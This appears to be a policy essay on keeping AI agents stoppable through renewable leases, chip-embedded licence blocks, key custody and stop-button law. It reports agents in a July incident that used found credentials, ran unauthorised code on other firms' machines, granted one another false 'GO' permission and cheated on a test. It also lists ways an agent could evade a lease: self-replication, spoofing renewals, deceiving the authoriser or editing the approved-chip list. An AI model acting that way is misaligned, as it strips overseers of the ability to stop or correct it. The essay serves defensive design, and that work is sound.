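If an agent could copy its model to computers outside its developer's control and keep the copy running there, the developer's lease could not stop it. Researchers call this self-replication. It takes much more than internet access, because the agent has to obtain the weights, find enough suitable hardware and prevent the hardware's owner from shutting down the copy.

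The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on the skills that self-replication requires. The models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The Institute cautions that success in these controlled tests does not show that a model could replicate itself under real conditions.

Suppose replication takes four steps, and success at each step does not depend on the others. An agent with a 5% chance of success at each step would complete all four about once in 160,000 attempts. With a 60% chance at each step, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The real chance could be far lower if one step is much harder than the average, or higher if the agent can retry a failed step without anyone noticing. The test scores are not enough to determine whether either condition applies.

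The July incident provides some evidence from outside a laboratory. Agents found working credentials, ran programs on other companies' machines and kept a shared project going for days, all of which could help with self-replication. But they did this to cheat on a test, and neither OpenAI nor METR describes them obtaining their own weights. The incident therefore does not show whether they would have succeeded at self-replication if they had tried.

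An agent might also continue its project without copying itself, by giving the work to a model that another company already runs. A lease on the first company's processors will not stop that model. The agent in September only sent questions to an outside chatbot, which is far short of handing over a project, but the incident shows that whether a lease stops a project can depend on whether the agent can communicate with other AI services.

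### False permission and false orders to stop

On the message board, the agents developed their own rules for giving permission. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait, "GO" to tell them to proceed and "VETO" to block a plan. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, though it had no more authority over those systems than the first.

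Another agent announced a risky action and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected. It waited about 40 seconds, received no answer and proceeded. A deny-by-default mechanism would have blocked the action because nobody had approved it.

The agents also had trouble knowing who was giving orders. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, some agents began signing important messages. METR counted 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A signature could at best show which agent had sent a message. It could not give that agent the right to approve an attack.

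A false message can also stop an agent that should keep running, so willingness to stop can be a weakness. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes an agent that stopped when a stranger posing as its owner ordered it to.

If an agent runs only while an engineer keeps renewing its lease, it can ignore stop messages from strangers and she can still stop it just as easily by not renewing. However, a stranger could shut it down by blocking her renewals.

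## Designs meant to hold against an adversary

A company can rely on an enforcement point only while its agents cannot control the machine that hosts it. In the July incident, agents took over machines that OpenAI had never meant them to control. Engineers could make the enforcement point harder for agents to reach by building it into the processors that run the agents' model. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a dead-man mechanism of this kind and assumes an opponent with money, expertise and physical possession of the chip.

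### A lease inside the chip

Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each AI chip. Every block performs a simple operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or moving data across the chip. The blocks work independently and follow the same steps.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the block does not perform its operation.
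2. The block generates a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip's owner sends it to an authoriser, the organisation that acts as renewer.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
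5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working until another licence arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie puts the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any of 36 trillion earlier licences at about one in 10 trillion trillion. The chip checks signatures with a public key, which cannot produce them, so it contains no secret that would let an attacker make licences. The messages can travel over an insecure connection, because tampering with a licence only makes the block reject it.

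Petrie chose a dead-man mechanism because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. The authoriser can stop such a chip by not sending it anything.

The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or some 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for each block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

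### Why thousands of blocks are harder to defeat than one

To defeat Petrie's design, an attacker has to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits beside them. This reverses the usual situation, in which a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

Suppose the attacker has to disable 5,000 blocks and each attempt has a 99.9% chance of success. This attacker would almost certainly defeat a chip with a single block, but the chance of disabling all 5,000 is 0.999 to the power 5,000, or about 0.7%. The attacker would then have to start again on the next chip. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so he can accept that someone might unlock a few at great expense.

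The 0.7% figure is valid only if the attacker has to defeat each block separately. One shared mistake in the signature check could let the attacker defeat every block, just as one flaw could defeat two enforcement points that run the same software. To address this, Petrie proposes putting several different designs on each chip, using different signature methods.

One of his designs uses no cryptography. The block stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each licence has to contain the 50 that the nonce selects. After about 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded them all might know half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in the next licence. At one guess a second, that would take about a year. This design is much weaker than a sound digital signature, but it would still work if someone found a way to break the signatures.

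*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a feasibility review of 20 proposed mechanisms, considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that resisting physical attacks takes extra circuitry, which Petrie's estimate mostly leaves out. Doubling the size of each block would still use only 1% of the H100's transistors, so the more serious doubt is whether anyone can make such small blocks secure. Another approach puts one larger guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. Ansari notes that this is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure.

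### Firmware licences, and how soon any of this could exist

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that needs no new hardware. It puts the licence check in the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip. Each licence names one chip, has a serial number and permits a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that time the chip's operations. The chip accepts only a licence with a higher serial number than any it has already used. When the permitted cycles run out, the chip halts and checks for another licence.

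Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could deploy this within a year, including on chips it had already sold. The tradeoff is weaker protection, because an attacker has only one check to defeat and, as Petrie acknowledges, the system is open to physical attack. A flaw in one firmware release could also remain exploitable indefinitely on chips whose owners never installed a later version.

An owner can also save unused firmware licences and keep running a chip after the regulator stops issuing them, a weakness that bears directly on leases. Petrie's example licence permits a million billion clock cycles, which would last about 7.7 days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. An owner with four spare licences could keep the chip running for about a month after a refusal. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof from the chip that it has used its old licences before they issue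 more.

The nonce in the later design largely prevents this, since nobody can sign a licence for a number that the block has not yet produced. But each licence adds to the allowance, so an owner could build up a reserve by obtaining several in quick succession unless the authoriser rationed them. In both designs the chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off, so anyone who can cut the power can also keep the chip from restarting without a new licence.

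Neither design is close to general use. Ansari rates embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development, his category for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread. If work had begun when his review appeared in April 2026, the chips would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that manufacturers meanwhile keep adding to the stock of chips without any such mechanism.

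### When the opponent is a program running on the chip

Petrie mainly considers a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret billion-dollar project, that wants to unlock chips in large numbers, but also considers a state attacking openly. Ansari's three levels of opponent are companies, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. All of these opponents are people who hold the chips and want to use them against an authority's wishes, whereas an AI agent is a program that runs on the chips.

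An agent is a weaker opponent in one respect, because it has no laboratory to cut into a chip. Unless people help it, much of the protection that thousands of security blocks provide is unnecessary. But an agent may have some control over what the chip computes, and Petrie considers calculations arranged to avoid the security blocks. He proposes checking the chip's layout and making sure that several blocks control every path.

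The agent has a better chance outside the chip. Licence requests pass through the owner's systems, and an agent that maintains those systems might prepare the requests. For firmware licences, Petrie suggests that owners could apply by email or through a web page, perhaps stating how they plan to use the chips. If an agent gave false information in an application and the authoriser believed it, the licence would carry a genuine signature and every block would accept it. Petrie does not cover the authorisation decision in his 2025 paper, saying only that a national regulator or a group of countries might make it.

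| How an agent might keep going | Effect of a licence check in the chip |
|---|---|
| Influencing the conditions for renewal | None, because the authoriser judges those conditions elsewhere |
| Manipulating the renewer | None, because a licence signed by mistake is valid |
| Spoofing the renewal signal | Blocked, unless the agent gets the use of the private key or finds a flaw that the blocks share |
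| Acting beyond the lease | Partly blocked, because licensed chips stop everywhere but other chips do not |

Even on licensed chips, licences give limited protection against an agent acting beyond the lease, because they permit a chip to run whatever program is on it. If an agent copied its model to another company's data centre, the copy would run on that company's valid licences. Refusing licences for the chips that run the original model could also cut off every other customer who uses them. Perez points out that an agent's program and its model ordinarily run on servers belonging to different firms, so the company that uses the agent may not own the chips that run the model.

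Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular models or approved tasks. Until then, a chip licence would suit shutting down a data centre better than stopping a single agent, for which the company would still need its own lease on accounts, machines and network access. Ansari rates cloud providers' ability to suspend accounts and restrict processors as deployable now, and providers already use it widely.

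A smuggler who owns the chips will try to keep them running, while a company whose agent has gone wrong will usually want to switch it off and can do so by cutting the power. The chip licence is most useful when the owner cannot stop the agent, does not want to, or has not noticed the problem. In the last case, the authoriser can help only if it has noticed the problem itself.

### Who holds the key

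Anyone who steals the authoriser's private key can make unlimited licences, and Petrie accepts that this would bypass the off-switch completely. Holtman's permission message has the same weakness. Petrie recommends keeping keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key. He also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all.

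Another protection is to require several organisations to sign. In the firmware paper, Petrie gives the example of requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. If there were nine regulators, a thief would need six keys, but four regulators would have to refuse to sign to stop the chips. Requiring all nine signatures would let any one regulator stop the chips, but losing one key would also stop them.

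A related proposal would require several parties to sign before a training run can start. Ansari calls it speculative and compares it to the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. No prototype exists, and designers have not settled what should happen when a party fails to respond. Under a lease, silence would count as a refusal, so an agent or an outsider could stop the chips by cutting off enough signatories.

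If somebody destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop for good, so Petrie wants encrypted backups in several places. But each backup is another copy to protect from theft.

To calculate how often nonces might repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences a day for every block. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, which is too many for people to sign by hand. A program would have to sign them, and people would decide only which chips to put on its approved list. An agent that managed to add its chips to that list could get licences without stealing the key. The list needs as much protection as the key, and no agent whose chips are on it should be able to edit it.

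Nuclear weapons provide a precedent for keeping a code away from whoever holds the locked object. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting its weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code from higher authority. One concern was that the troops guarding American weapons in Europe, or thieves, might use them without the president's approval. Some later locks disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

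Permissive action links, like Petrie's blocks, are designed on the assumption that the holder may be an opponent, and they withhold a function until permission arrives. However, they protect a decision that leaders expect to make rarely, if ever, and would consider carefully. Nobody has to renew permission every day for a million weapons, and a weapon cannot write the report used to decide whether to release it. Permissive action links are therefore a good precedent for key custody but a poor one for routine renewal.

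### How long a lease should last

If the decision to refuse is equally likely to come at any point during a lease, half of the lease remains on average. An agent would then keep running for another 12 hours under a 24-hour lease, or five minutes under a ten-minute lease. The difference could matter a great deal, because on 19 July OpenAI's agents gained full control of a machine within four hours of the alert.

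Long leases are useful when the network fails. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would give staff time to restore the connection or carry new licences to the data centre on a storage device. If a company always renews at the last moment, a one-hour network failure at a random time has about a 4% chance of covering a renewal with a 24-hour lease, and is certain to cover one with a ten-minute lease.

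The company can protect itself against longer failures by renewing early, but this also gives a refused agent more time.

| Length of lease | Time between renewals | Longest network failure it always survives | Average time left after a decision to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | None | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | None | 5 minutes |
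| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

If a lease lasts *L* hours and the company renews it every *r* hours, the agent keeps running through any failure shorter than *L* − *r* hours. It also keeps running for at least *L* − *r* hours if the company refuses to renew the lease, because the enforcement point receives nothing whether the line is broken or the company has refused.

Adding an off-button eases the trade-off. The engineer could send a signed stop order as soon as she decided to refuse, and the rest of the lease would matter only if the order failed to arrive. An agent that could block the order would still have the rest of the lease, so the lease should be no longer than the company could tolerate in that case.

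A ten-minute lease needs 144 renewals a day, too many for a person to consider. As a compromise, the engineer could give approval once a day and let a program send ten-minute renewals while that approval lasts. The agent would then stop within ten minutes if she withdrew her approval, and within about a day if she disappeared. But the company would have to keep the agent away from the renewal key that the program holds.

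Leases on chips set allowances in work instead of hours. Petrie's security blocks count operations, so a chip running at a tenth of its usual speed could make the same allowance last ten times as long. Such an allowance limits how much computing an agent could do after a refusal, which is useful if the concern is training a new model. It does little to prevent the agent from deleting a database, because sending the command takes almost no computing. Clock cycles are a closer measure of time, and O'Gara and colleagues also list ordinary clock time as something a chip could measure. The lease needs a deadline in hours or minutes if the agent could do harm with a few commands.

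No lease length helps until the renewer knows something is wrong. An unwanted agent runs for as long as it takes somebody to notice the problem, plus whatever remains of the lease.

| Time until somebody notices | Average total with a 24-hour lease | Average total with a 10-minute lease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13 hours | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| 10 days | 10 days 12 hours | 10 days 5 minutes |
| Never | No limit | No limit |

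The shorter lease cuts the total by more than 90% if somebody notices within an hour, but by less than 5% if it takes ten days. More frequent renewals create more chances to notice, but better evidence would help the renewer much more.

### What the law requires

Perez observes that hardware licences reverse the usual default, since a system stops unless someone renews its authorisation. He adds that their value depends on who decides and on what evidence. The law could settle both questions but has hardly addressed them so far. Perez surveyed forty instruments and found seven with binding stopping requirements. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other four act on a service or someone's use of it, for instance by suspending the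 service.

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to let the person overseeing it interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". In July 2026 the EU postponed its high-risk rules, so this duty will not apply before December 2027. A one-hour lease would probably not satisfy this requirement, because an overseer who saw a danger at 9:20 might have to wait until 10:00 for the system to stop. A company could add a lease to the button, but the article does not require one or give any public authority the power to press the button.

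The Korean and Vietnamese laws also depend on someone noticing a danger and acting. In South Korea, a central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension or recall.

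No AI-specific law in the United States gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would do so, but Congress had not enacted it by 4 October. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off access to it and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after certain kinds of incident. This would make off-buttons more dependable, but someone would still have to use them.

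A failed California bill came closer to deny by default. Under the PAUSE Act, if a user of a companion chatbot twice showed credible signs of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the case. If the moderator did nothing, the chatbot would have stayed silent. The bill applied only to such conversations, and the moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator.

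Perez describes no binding provision under which permission to run expires unless someone renews it. No instrument in force covers the computing hardware either, so nothing in his survey would require Petrie's licences or the firmware version. The voluntary accord that the White House and six technology companies signed in September 2026 recommends controls and audits but does not cover halting an AI system.

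Perez's own proposal puts its time limit on the order to stop. In an emergency, an authority could order cloud providers and other infrastructure firms to interrupt an agent. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed it was still needed. This would protect firms from a stop that officials had forgotten about. It would also mean that an agent could gain by delaying or confusing the authority, although each order would set conditions for restarting and name who could certify that they had been met.

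There is even less law on whether a stop must work against the system it is meant to stop. The closest statement is in recital 73 of the AI Act, under which oversight should include "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not impose duties of their own. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report some incidents in which a model uses deception to subvert the developer's controls, but these reports come after the model has acted.

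Perez does not describe a binding duty to test a stop mechanism on an AI system that has a reason to avoid being stopped. Such a duty could fit in the AI Act, which already requires providers of high-risk systems to assess their oversight measures in technical documentation before putting a system on the market. Regulators could ask providers to include the results of trials in which the system had unfinished work and a chance to interfere with its own shutdown.
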